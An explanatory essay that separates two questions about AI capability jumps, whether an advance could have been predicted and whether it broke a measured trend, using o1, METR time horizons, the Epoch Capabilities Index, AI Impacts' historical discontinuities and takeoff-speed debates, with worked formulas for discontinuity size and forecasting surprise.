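# Foreseeability and Discontinuity as Separate Questions About AI Capability Jumps

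## Capability jumps and the two questions asked about them

A capability jump is a large gain in what the best AI systems can do between one system and the next. One came on September 12, 2024, when the AI company OpenAI announced o1 and released a preview version of it. o1 is a reasoning model. An ordinary language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. To make a reasoning model, developers train a language model further, largely by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with a reward for good results), to work through a problem at length before answering. The gain in test results was large. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports scores on the 2024 AIME, a 15-problem exam for the strongest high school mathematics students in the United States. The earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74%.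 (A table in the same announcement puts GPT-4o at 9.3%.)

One reaction to a jump like this is that anyone could have seen it coming, and the method behind o1 did resemble earlier ones. Van Doorn, Topaz and Rute (2024) discussed it on the day of the announcement in *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"*, a chat thread for people who use computers to check proofs. Rute called the approach "very reminiscent" of methods that worked for formal theorem proving. *OpenAI o1 results*, from ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles, describes o1 as a fuller use of a known trick, asking a model to think step by step. Both remarks were made after the release and concern where the method came from. Predicting how well o1 would score is harder.

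The other reaction is that the jump broke the trend. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, keeps an index of overall model capability. The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year on that index, compared with 6 for the best models without reasoning.

These two reactions answer different questions, which require different evidence. The first answers the foreseeability question, which is whether someone could have predicted the advance from the information available at a stated earlier date, at a stated level of detail and with a stated probability. Checking this requires records from before September 2024 of what researchers knew, what they had tried and what anyone had forecast. The second answers the discontinuity question, which is whether the advance pushed a progress metric (a number that researchers track over time to measure capability) substantially above the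 extrapolation of its own past, and if so, by how many years of progress at the earlier rate. This wording follows *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* by AI Impacts, a research group that has studied sudden advances in many technologies. Checking for a discontinuity requires a series of past measurements and a line through them, regardless of what anybody expected.

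### How researchers measure capability

Answering the discontinuity question requires a metric, and the most familiar kind is a benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers give to many models to compare them. OpenAI used the AIME as a benchmark for o1 because the best models were already doing so well on two older mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, that the scores no longer distinguished them.

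A jump that is large on one benchmark can be barely noticeable on another. In OpenAI's table, o1 scores 74.4% on AIME, up from 9.3% for GPT-4o, and 94.8% on MATH, up from 60.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, the score rises only from 88.0% to 90.8%.

MMLU was close to saturation, the point at which models score so near the maximum that further gains in ability cannot show. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years. Differences in ability can also be hidden at the bottom of the scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the first GPT and GPT-2, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. As models improve, their scores on a benchmark tend to follow an S-shaped curve that is flat at first,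 then steep, then flat again. A sudden rise in one score can therefore reflect either a sudden gain in ability or ordinary gains that have moved models onto the steep part of that benchmark's curve.

Researchers have tried two main ways around this. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measured models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Most of the team worked at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They compiled 170 tasks, mainly in software and machine learning, that take people from one second to 30 hours. In a three-second task, the model picks out which of four files is a shell script. In an eight-hour task, it must make a tool for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster.

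The team then hired skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. (For 21 tasks they had only researchers' estimates.) Each model attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. For each model they fitted this curve:

$$p(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

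Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and it turns zero into one half. The model's predicted success rate is therefore 50% on tasks of length *h*, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%, and it was four to six times shorter for the models in the study.

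A time horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes people, not by how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A horizon of about two hours also does not mean even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are cleaner than most real work because they are self-contained and a program can score the result.

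Time horizons also show why researchers so often plot AI progress on a logarithmic scale. In the study by Kwa and colleagues, GPT-2, from 2019, has a 50% time horizon of two seconds, and o3, a reasoning model from 2025, has one of 110 minutes. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or nearly twelve doublings. On an ordinary axis, the early models would all lie flat along the bottom and the last few would shoot upwards. A logarithmic axis gives equal ratios equal distances, so the step from two seconds to four takes up as much room as the step from one hour to two, and steady doubling becomes a straight line. The team fitted such a line and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. "The trend" here means doubling at a constant rate.

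Log scales are common on the horizontal axis too. In OpenAI's charts for o1, AIME accuracy rises smoothly with compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model or produce an answer. But the compute axis is logarithmic, so each further step to the right requires several times as much compute as the one before.

The trend line through past time horizons is an estimate, and it can change. In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set to 228 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, compared with 165 on the old tasks. Much of the change came from re-measuring existing models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Using the new figures, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* argued that horizons were now growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, which repeats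 the "it broke the trend" reaction on a different metric.

Time horizons also have a ceiling, though a higher one. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the larger task set as nearly saturated, and since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. As fewer tasks remain hard enough, the estimates depend more on choices in the analysis. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in METR's fitting procedure lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

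The second way around saturation is to join many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which drew on 41 benchmarks in mid-2026, as Epoch AI's *Overview* describes. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different papers. It works because models overlap. If two models have taken one benchmark, and one of them has also taken a harder benchmark along with a third model, then all three can go on the same scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b*:

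$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit its recorded scores. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes them by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. A ten-point gain is half the distance between those two models, but a score of 160 does not mean that a model is twice as capable as one at 80.

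Differences in slope explain much of why the same advance looks so different from one benchmark to another. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope.

The fit uses no release dates or compute figures, so any trend over time in the index is a finding rather than an assumption. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, found that the capability of the best models had risen in roughly a straight line. They also found that capability on their scale tracks the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly closely (R² = 0.85), so a straight line on their scale corresponds to steady doubling of the time horizon. The main weakness is that the index reduces each model's capability to a single number. Claude models do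 better than the fit predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests work with images, so a jump confined to one kind of skill could partly disappear into the average.

### Where the two questions became entangled

People began conflating the two questions before reasoning models existed, in a dispute about takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. According to AI Impacts' summary, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes to days, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a slow one as lasting decades or centuries.

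In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the speed of AI takeoff before a large blog readership. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2022), Hanson expected a gradual change over decades, like the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected the change to take between a few hours and a few years. The AI researcher Paul Christiano took up the gradual side in *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), where he contrasted a breakthrough inside a small group with a "continuous acceleration". His test for a slow takeoff is whether world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

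Christiano's test concerns the shape of a curve, and one could apply it afterwards without asking whether anyone had predicted the result. But the case for slow takeoff also included the claim that people would see what was happening in time to prepare, and the argument kept shifting from the curve to what people would know. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the subject in a long online chat, Yudkowsky brought up AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. He said that AlphaGo contained little new technology and yet broke the trend in Go performance. He added that one can always look back over the history of an invention and find earlier systems that seem to foreshadow it. The AlphaGo example is about a break in a metric, whereas the remark about looking back is about how easy prediction seems once the result is known.

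The vocabulary made things worse, starting with the word "slow". In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon recalls long assuming that a slow takeoff meant one that took more calendar time, when Christiano meant a smooth one. Raemon thinks a smooth takeoff may well be faster than a sudden one, because AI would speed up AI research from early on. Alexander (2023), in *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, makes a similar point about a model by the researcher Tom Davidson. Progress in that model is gradual throughout, yet AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in only about three years.

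Many people switched to "continuous", which has its own problem. The forum post *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* defines a continuous takeoff as one in which AI develops much as "we would have expected" from extrapolating past progress. This definition combines the shape of the progress curve with people's expectations, so a reader can easily conclude that continuous progress is predictable by definition. People have objected to the word for this reason, and simple curves show that continuity and predictability are different. A staircase with even steps is mathematically discontinuous, but after a few steps it is easy to predict the next one. An S-shaped curve is notoriously hard to extrapolate from its flat early part, even though it is continuous. Ho and colleagues note the same problem with benchmark scores, which are especially hard to forecast before models reach the steep part.

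## What it means for an advance to break a trend

AI Impacts gives the size of a discontinuity in years, a unit that works as well for ships as for test scores. As AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains, the researchers take the progress since the last data point, work out how long that much progress would have taken at the earlier rate, and subtract the time that really passed:

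$$D = \frac{m_{\text{new}} - m_{\text{last}}}{r} - (t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{last}}), \qquad r = \frac{m_{\text{last}} - m_{\text{first}}}{t_{\text{last}} - t_{\text{first}}}$$

Here *m* is the value of the metric, *t* is the date, and *r* is the average yearly progress between the first and last points of the trend so far. In AI Impacts' example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. At that rate, the 200-unit increase would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

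Suppose now that a metric reads 80, 90 and 100 in successive years, and then 160. It had been rising by 10 a year, so a rise of 60 is six years of progress. One of those years was due anyway, which leaves a discontinuity of five years. This assumes a linear trend, one that adds the same amount every year. An exponential trend adds the same percentage every year, and for it the formula uses the logarithm of the metric. Going from 80 to 100 in two years means growth of about 11.8% a year. At that rate, the rise from 100 to 160 would take

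$$\frac{\ln(160/100)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(100/80)} \approx 4.2 \text{ years,}$$

so the discontinuity shrinks to about 3.2 years. The early readings give little help in choosing between the two curves. The exponential passes through 89.4 in the middle year, when the metric read 90, and most real measurements are noisier than that.

Because of the subtraction in the formula, progress that only catches up with the past trend does not count. If a metric stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress at once, *D* is zero. The formula doesn't work for a metric that has never moved, because *r* is then zero. For example, the first scooter of a new brand takes the number of such scooters from zero to one, which would be infinitely many years of progress at once. AI Impacts treats cases like this separately. The same problem arises when a model first solves a problem on a benchmark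 where every earlier model scored 0%.

### The search for jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts applied this measure to a wide range of technologies, mostly between 2015 and 2019. The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress from friends, from questions on Facebook and Quora, and from a bounty scheme that, according to Discover Magazine, paid between $50 and $500 for a strong example. For each technology they studied, they looked for a metric with usable historical data and decided by eye what the trend had been before each data point. They assumed the trend was linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and leaned towards exponential in ambiguous cases.

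*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarizes the results for 37 trends (38 by the count on the project's main page). Ten events each put at least one trend clearly more than a century ahead of the best guess based on past progress. They were the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental missiles and a high-temperature superconductor. Another five caused clear discontinuities of ten to a hundred years. A further 48 put some trend at least ten years ahead of the best guess, but the earlier trend was too uncertain for the departure to be clearly remarkable.

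The George Washington Bridge broke the trend in suspension bridge spans. Between 1826 and 1929, the record span grew from 176 to 564 metres, an average of 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the new bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, an increase that would have taken more than a century at the old rate (Korzekwa 2020, *Description vs simulated prediction*).

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "robust" if it is a clear departure from an established trend. A researcher judges, without a formula, whether the new point lies outside every plausible continuation of the earlier data. For example, the height of the tallest structures rose from five metres to thirteen over seven thousand years, and then the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt reached 62.5 metres, which Grace counts as a robust discontinuity. The Meidum Pyramid, which came next, was also more than a thousand years ahead of the calculated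 trend, but Grace does not count it because there was no longer a clear trend after Djoser.

Most of the discontinuities did not pass this test. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the project's main page, lists 88, of which only 20 are robust. One event can cause discontinuities in several trends. Grace describes much of the data as somewhat unreliable and expects more work to change many details, but would be surprised if it added or removed more than three events from the robust list.

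The AI Impacts study included two AI trends, chess ratings and errors in an image-labelling contest, and neither had a discontinuity of ten years. Ten years is a very high threshold for a fast-moving metric. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons double every 207 days. At that rate, a ten-year discontinuity would need a roughly 200,000-fold increase on top of normal progress. Two extra years of progress would multiply the time horizon by more than eleven and still fall far short of the threshold. For AI it therefore makes more sense to report the size of a discontinuity than to ask whether it passes ten years.

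### What a list of jumps can say about how common they are

Of the 38 trends, 32% had at least one large, robust discontinuity. AI Impacts chose the trends because somebody thought they might contain a jump, so Grace treats the 32% as at best an upper bound on the chance that any given technology will jump. Even that bound is uncertain, because the team examined some trends over limited periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

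The forum post *a prior for technological discontinuities* examines 50 technologies, chosen roughly at random, and finds big discontinuities in 4 to 12 of them (8% to 24%). Its definition of "big" may not match AI Impacts' definition, so the two results are hard to compare closely, but its rate is lower than AI Impacts', as one would expect from a sample that wasn't assembled by looking for jumps.

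The share of trends with a discontinuity is also awkward to apply to AI, since a trend with two thousand years of history has had many more chances to jump than one with ten. Grace also gives a yearly rate, which averages 0.001 large, robust discontinuities per trend, or one in a thousand years. The same selection inflates this rate.

A list assembled this way is more useful for arguing that jumps are rare than that they are common. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) use it to argue that if an extensive search for jumps turned up only a few, the base rate must be fairly low. However, the search somewhat raised Grace's estimate of how common large discontinuities are, partly because the team came across many in places where they were not looking for them.

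### Metric, curve and data

The choice of metric matters here as much as the choice of benchmark does in AI. In 1919, Alcock and Brown flew nonstop across the Atlantic about four times as fast as the best passenger liners. AI Impacts counts this as a 351-year discontinuity in transatlantic passenger speed. Airspeed records, by contrast, had no discontinuity of more than ten years until 1956. Planes had been getting steadily faster since 1903, but that progress could not affect the Atlantic record until a plane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop. The 1919 flight therefore added sixteen years of improvement to the record at once. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' first plane had had the range to make the crossing, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

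Some kinds of metric jump more than others. Grace separates features of a product, such as the size of a ship, from measures closer to the activity's overall purpose. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, and the other 22 metrics averaged 0.7. A builder who wants the biggest ship can often get it by giving up something else, such as profit, but there is less room for that trade when the goal is overall performance. Shah and colleagues add that when thousands of researchers work on many parts of a problem, a breakthrough in one part often adds little to overall progress, because the other parts hold it back or because it is only one contribution among many.

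This is a reason to expect a broad measure of AI capability to be smoother than a single benchmark, but not a guarantee. Grace points out that a broad record can suddenly start rising faster when a narrower, faster trend overtakes it. For example, rockets could climb steadily higher for years without affecting the overall altitude record, which would start rising faster as soon as they passed everything else.

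The period used to calculate the earlier rate can matter even more than the metric. The Eiffel Tower, completed in 1889, was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest freestanding structure then standing. Both calculations compare the tower with the same previous record holder, the Washington Monument. For the all-time record, AI Impacts averaged progress over nearly twelve thousand years, most of which saw hardly any progress. For structures still standing, it used the ten years before the tower, when the record was rising by about two metres a year.

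The result can also depend heavily on the choice of curve, as the Great Eastern shows. The ship, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any before it. AI Impacts had no long record of the largest ships of all kinds, so it used the largest ships of the British Royal Navy. This substitution has some basis, because three years before the launch the largest ship in the world was only slightly bigger than the navy's largest. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size*, the Great Eastern was 416 years ahead of an exponential trend in tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, and 407 years ahead in displacement, the ship's weight.

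But the navy's ships had been growing faster than an exponential. A hyperbola fits their tonnage well:

$$\text{tonnage} = \left(\frac{1}{c \cdot \text{year} + d}\right)^{1/3}$$

The constant *c* is negative, so the denominator shrinks every year until it reaches zero in about 1869, when the formula gives a ship of infinite size. On this curve the Great Eastern was only 11 years ahead of the trend in tonnage, and about 13 in displacement. Since the curve reaches every size by about 1869, a ship from 1858 can be at most about 11 years early, however large it is.

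The navy's own tonnage record shows the same effect, with eleven discontinuities of more than ten years on a linear or exponential trend and none on the hyperbola. The hyperbola described the past better, but it failed completely as a prediction, because on many measures no larger ship appeared for about forty years. A curve that bends upwards steeply enough can make any jump look normal, so someone who uses one to deny a discontinuity should also accept what it implies for the following decade.

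Sparse data can make a trend appear to jump. AI Impacts had figures for European book production only every fifty or hundred years, and found four discontinuities of more than a century in them. Grace thinks it unsurprising that a point is sometimes a hundred years ahead when the gaps are that wide and the trend is somewhat noisy. Missing records have a similar effect. Two cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of their trend, much further ahead than Eli Whitney's famous gin of 1793, but there may have been intermediate machines that nobody recorded.

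The problem also occurs when researchers plot AI models by size rather than by date. Shah and colleagues note that if there are five models and the largest used many thousands of times as much compute as the smallest, a smooth improvement can look sudden because there are no models in the gaps between them to show the slope.

### Level jumps and slope changes

A metric can depart from its trend in two ways that have very different consequences. In a level jump, it rises above the old line once and then carries on at the old rate. In a slope change, the rate itself changes and stays changed. The example from the start of this section could continue in either way:

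| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level jump | 80 | 90 | 100 | 160 | 170 | 180 | 190 |
| Slope change | 80 | 90 | 100 | 130 | 160 | 190 | 220 |

In year 4, the level jump is a discontinuity of five years on the linear trend, while the slope change is a discontinuity of only two. By year 6, the metric with the slope change is ahead, and its lead keeps growing. *D* measures how far one point lies from the trend line, so it shows a level jump immediately but can show little of a change in rate that eventually matters more.

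Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, the land speed record went from rising 1.8 miles per hour a year to rising 164. Yet AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years' progress when it treated the records as one linear trend, because the new records came so close together that none was far above the one before. Dividing the history into several shorter trends produces four discontinuities, of between 12 and 25 years' progress.

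Infrequent measurement can also make a change in slope look like a jump in level. Suppose a metric has been growing by one unit a year and, just after a measurement, starts growing by three. The next measurement, fifty years later, shows 150 units of progress. The formula gives a discontinuity of 100 years, although no single year added more than two extra years of progress at the old rate. The printing press may be partly an example, since the clearest change in the book data is that the doubling time of production fell from 104 years to 43.

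Level jumps and slope changes often come together. In a quick look at the 38 trends, Grace found a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. If the pattern is real, a jump is a warning that further fast progress is more likely, but Grace says the observation needs checking.

On the day of the jump, nobody can tell from the metric alone whether it is a one-off gain or the start of faster progress. AI Impacts usually keeps the old trend after one surprising point and starts a new, faster one only after two in a row. Waiting for more points reduces the risk of mistaking a one-off gain for a faster trend, but it means using an outdated rate for a while if progress really has sped up.

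### Calendar time or inputs

All the calculations so far track capability over time. An advance may look quite different if we instead plot capability against the inputs to AI progress (compute, data and research effort).

Suppose each doubling of inputs adds 10 points to the metric that reads 80, 90, 100 and 160 in successive years. If developers used 1, 2 and 4 units of inputs in the first three years, they need 256 in the fourth to reach 160. The metric shows a five-year discontinuity when plotted against time, but all four points lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of inputs. The 60-point jump in the fourth year came from an abrupt increase in inputs, equal to six doublings.

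The reverse can also happen. Suppose that in the fourth year someone finds a much more efficient method, and the developers use it to save money rather than to build the best system they can. The metric rises to 110, in line with the calendar trend, but with only an eighth of a unit of inputs. Under the old relationship, that amount would have produced a score of 50. The advance therefore appears as a 60-point jump when the metric is plotted against inputs, even though the plot against time shows no break.

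Google DeepMind's approach to safety relies on an assumption about the second kind of plot. Shah and colleagues call this assumption approximate continuity. It holds that general AI capabilities will "scale fairly smoothly and predictably" with compute, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. They don't assume the same about calendar time, so progress could become extremely fast from year to year and still be continuous in their sense.

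Shah and colleagues allow for some surprises, which is why the continuity is only approximate. They accept a sudden improvement if it is small enough that a model does not go from complete inability to reliable success in one step. Such improvements must also be rare and confined to narrow skills. But if capabilities accelerated drastically enough relative to inputs, Shah and colleagues would count that as a jump even if no single step was abrupt.

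The word "predictably" adds the question of foreseeability to a definition that is otherwise about the shape of a curve. Even when capability rises smoothly with inputs, a person can forecast capability only if they also know how much the inputs will grow. In the example with 256 units, the relationship held perfectly, but a person who expected 8 units that year would still have been badly wrong.

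Shah and colleagues mainly have in mind AI that can do machine learning research as well as human experts. Developers could run many copies of such systems, which would sharply increase the amount of research effort. Shah and colleagues think there is a significant chance that this would cause a large discontinuity in calendar time. They still expect capability to stay on trend relative to inputs, since the additional research effort would be what caused the acceleration. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development at the company as of October 2026, although AI is automating some parts of the work.

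Inputs are harder to measure than dates. Compute is fairly easy to count, but research effort has no agreed unit, especially when AI systems supply part of it. If people estimate the effort only after seeing the result, they can always conclude that a large advance must have taken a lot of effort, and approximate continuity becomes as hard to refute as the hyperbola for ships. The assumption can be tested only if someone measures the inputs independently of the capability.

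Shah and colleagues consider it unlikely but possible that a radically different training technique, even one within today's general approach, would be a discontinuous improvement on what came before. Such a technique would have its own relationship between inputs and capability, so the old trend line would no longer apply on either axis.

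## What it means for an advance to be foreseeable

To call an advance foreseen is to claim that somebody predicted it, and that a record from before the event shows this. To call it foreseeable is to claim that somebody could have predicted it, whether or not anyone did. The claim of foreseeability needs a more careful definition, because almost anything is foreseeable if the date is late enough and the description vague enough. An event *E*, described at a given level of detail, was foreseeable at date *t* to degree *p* if a competent reasoner with the information available at *t* would have given it a probability of *p* or more:

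$$P_R(E \mid I_t) \ge p$$

Here *R* is the reasoner and *I* is the information. People who disagree about whether an advance was foreseeable have often assumed a different *R* or *I*.

### Four claims that sound alike

"People saw it coming" can mean that someone foresaw the advance, that experts generally expected it, that it was foreseeable from public information, or that it was foreseeable only to insiders. Some of these claims can be true of an advance when others are false.

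An individual can foresee what most experts do not. According to the forum post *Futurism's Track Record*, very few leading intellectuals in 1955 thought human-level AI was technically feasible, apart from Alan Turing, John von Neumann, I. J. Good and a few others. A correct prediction can also be luck. One commenter on the post points to a 1946 story by Murray Leinster with networked home computers and something like a search engine. Another replies that magazines published so much science fiction that a reader could find a plausible match for almost any later invention. The story shows that somebody had the idea in 1946, but not that a competent reasoner would have given it a high probability.

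Experts can also expect something that the public record gives no reason to expect. If most researchers in a field have heard privately that one laboratory is close to a result, they will expect it, but an outsider who has read every published paper will not.

In other cases published information is enough, and insiders have no special advantage. In 1995 the textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. They correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997 (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2020).

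Sometimes only insiders can foresee an advance. The day before OpenAI announced o1, the staff who had prepared the announcement knew the model's AIME score, but the public did not. Good evidence that insiders have an advantage in forecasting many years ahead is harder to find. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, suggest one possible case, a 1991 novel by Ralph Peters, then a US Army intelligence officer, that described some of the weapons of 2020 with "uncanny accuracy".

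### Changing one part of the definition at a time

**The date.** *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that shorter-range forecasts were more accurate. It counted a forecast as successful if its date was off by at most 30% of the forecast's length, so a ten-year forecast could miss by three years. According to Kott and Perconti's summary, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with only 14% of longer ones. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same rule to forecasts of ten years or more and found no further decline, with success rates of 34% at ten years and 37% beyond twenty. But the rule allows a thirty-year forecast to miss by nine years, which makes distant dates easier to hit.

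In Mullins's sample, forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 49% of the time. Forecasts from expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time, compared with about 21% expected from random guessing. Nearly all of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report, so this is weak evidence about experts in general, but it is still a reason not to equate "competent reasoner" with "expert".

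Whether an advance is foreseeable depends partly on what information the forecaster has. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six AI models on questions about 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. For 500 of these advances, they compared models with no web search, with search limited to information from before the end of the model's training data, and with unrestricted search. They scored predicted dates from 0 to 1. On advances after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 gained 0.07 from the limited search and another 0.44 from the unrestricted one. Unrestricted search lets a model look up the answer, so the 0.44 gain includes both dates the model failed to work out and dates nobody could have worked out.

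One of the questions was whether, by December 2025, a method would show that drugs with a particular effect on an opioid receptor strengthen pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered no, partly because the claim was so narrow. The answer was wrong, but the reasoning was sound, because each added condition can only lower the probability. The same advance can therefore be foreseeable when described broadly but not when described narrowly.

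### Kind, method, size and date

A prediction can specify an advance's kind (what will be possible), method (how), size (how large a gain) and date (when). The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) similarly includes invention, timing, characteristics and performance in its definition of technology forecasting. For o1, the kind might be "language models will become much better at competition mathematics". The method was reinforcement learning on long reasoning, the size was the rise in the AIME score, and the date was September 2024.

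Forecasters do best at predicting what kind of advance will happen. Kott and Perconti collected 81 statements about the military technology of 2020 from five works written in the 1990s. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed as a tested prototype, was on sale or was in use anywhere in the world. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Kott and Perconti contrast this with the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long-range forecasts, but the figures measure different things. Fye and colleagues required a forecast to get roughly the right year, while Kott and Perconti counted a forecast about 2020 as a success even if the technology arrived in 2005.

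The 0.76 is also the average accuracy of the predictions, not the share of new technologies that somebody predicted. Kott and Perconti did not count the technologies their forecasters missed, and they consider this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study.

Mullins's data allow a fairer comparison because they show, for the same forecasts, whether each event happened and whether it happened on time. Of 423 forecast events, about 236 (56%) happened at some point, but only 152 (36%) happened close enough to the stated date. It is less clear whether experts or quantitative methods are better at predicting kind. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. In Mullins's sample, however, only a third of the events that experts forecast ever happened, compared with two-thirds of those forecast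 from numerical trends.

Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 picked the right method from four options 79% of the time, but was right only 49% of the time about whether an advance would happen, no better than chance. These results are a weak counterexample because the "whether" questions were mostly as narrow as the opioid one, so they tested method and size as well as kind. Choosing a method from a list is also much easier than thinking of one. When GPT-5.4 had to propose its own method, its proposals scored only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to what the scientists did.

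The kind of advance is easier to predict than its size or date because many different futures would make the prediction true. The advance can come from any method, and a prediction without a deadline can never be proved wrong. One commenter on *Futurism's Track Record* gives the example of airships, which were proposed in the late 17th century and first flew in the middle of the 19th. The size of an advance depends on how well a method works, which researchers often learn only by trying it, and on how much money and compute they put into it. The date depends on these factors and on when a company decides to build and release the system.

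The probabilities also multiply. Suppose that in early 2024 a forecaster gave 90% to the kind of advance that o1 turned out to be. Given that, she gave 40% to the method, then 30% to a gain of about the right size, and then 25% to the right few months. Her probability for the full description was

$$0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 0.25 = 0.027,$$

or less than 3%, although she was nearly sure of the kind.

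### Surprise in bits

Surprise is how improbable an event was by a given forecaster's earlier probabilities. The usual unit is the bit:

$$S = -\log_2 p$$

An event the forecaster gave a 50% probability carries 1 bit of surprise, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. An event given 25% carries 2 bits, and one given 7% carries about 3.8 bits, slightly less than four heads in a row from a fair coin. An event the forecaster called impossible carries infinite surprise.

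Multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding bits of surprise. For the forecaster above, the kind of advance contributed 0.15 bits, the method 1.3, the size 1.7 and the date 2, for a total of about 5.2. She could truthfully say both that she had expected something like o1 and that its arrival in that form surprised her a lot.

One large surprise does not show that somebody forecasts badly. Even if her probabilities are accurate, about one in fourteen of the events she gives 7% will happen. A forecaster can also be consistently wrong in one direction without any single large surprise. Suppose she names, for each of ten advances, the date by which it is as likely as not to have arrived. Each early arrival is only one bit of surprise. If her dates are accurate and the advances are independent, the chance that all ten arrive early is 1 in 1,024, or ten bits. If that happens, her dates are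 almost certainly too late in general. The advances may not be independent, though, because a single unexpected cause, such as a better training method, could bring many of them forward together.

The way researchers choose events can also make forecasts look biased in one direction. All six models that Wu and colleagues tested dated advances too late, with median errors from four months to more than two years. But the test included only advances that had happened by March 2026. Even a good forecaster's dates would tend to be too late for such a list, because it leaves out advances that were expected by then but took longer. Over longer periods, both Fye and colleagues and Mullins found that predicted dates were about as likely to be too early as too late.

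### Testing what a competent reasoner would have thought

Real forecasters and programs can stand in for the "competent reasoner" in the definition. On its own, the phrase is too vague to test, because the reasoner is hypothetical and each side in a dispute can imagine one who agrees with them.

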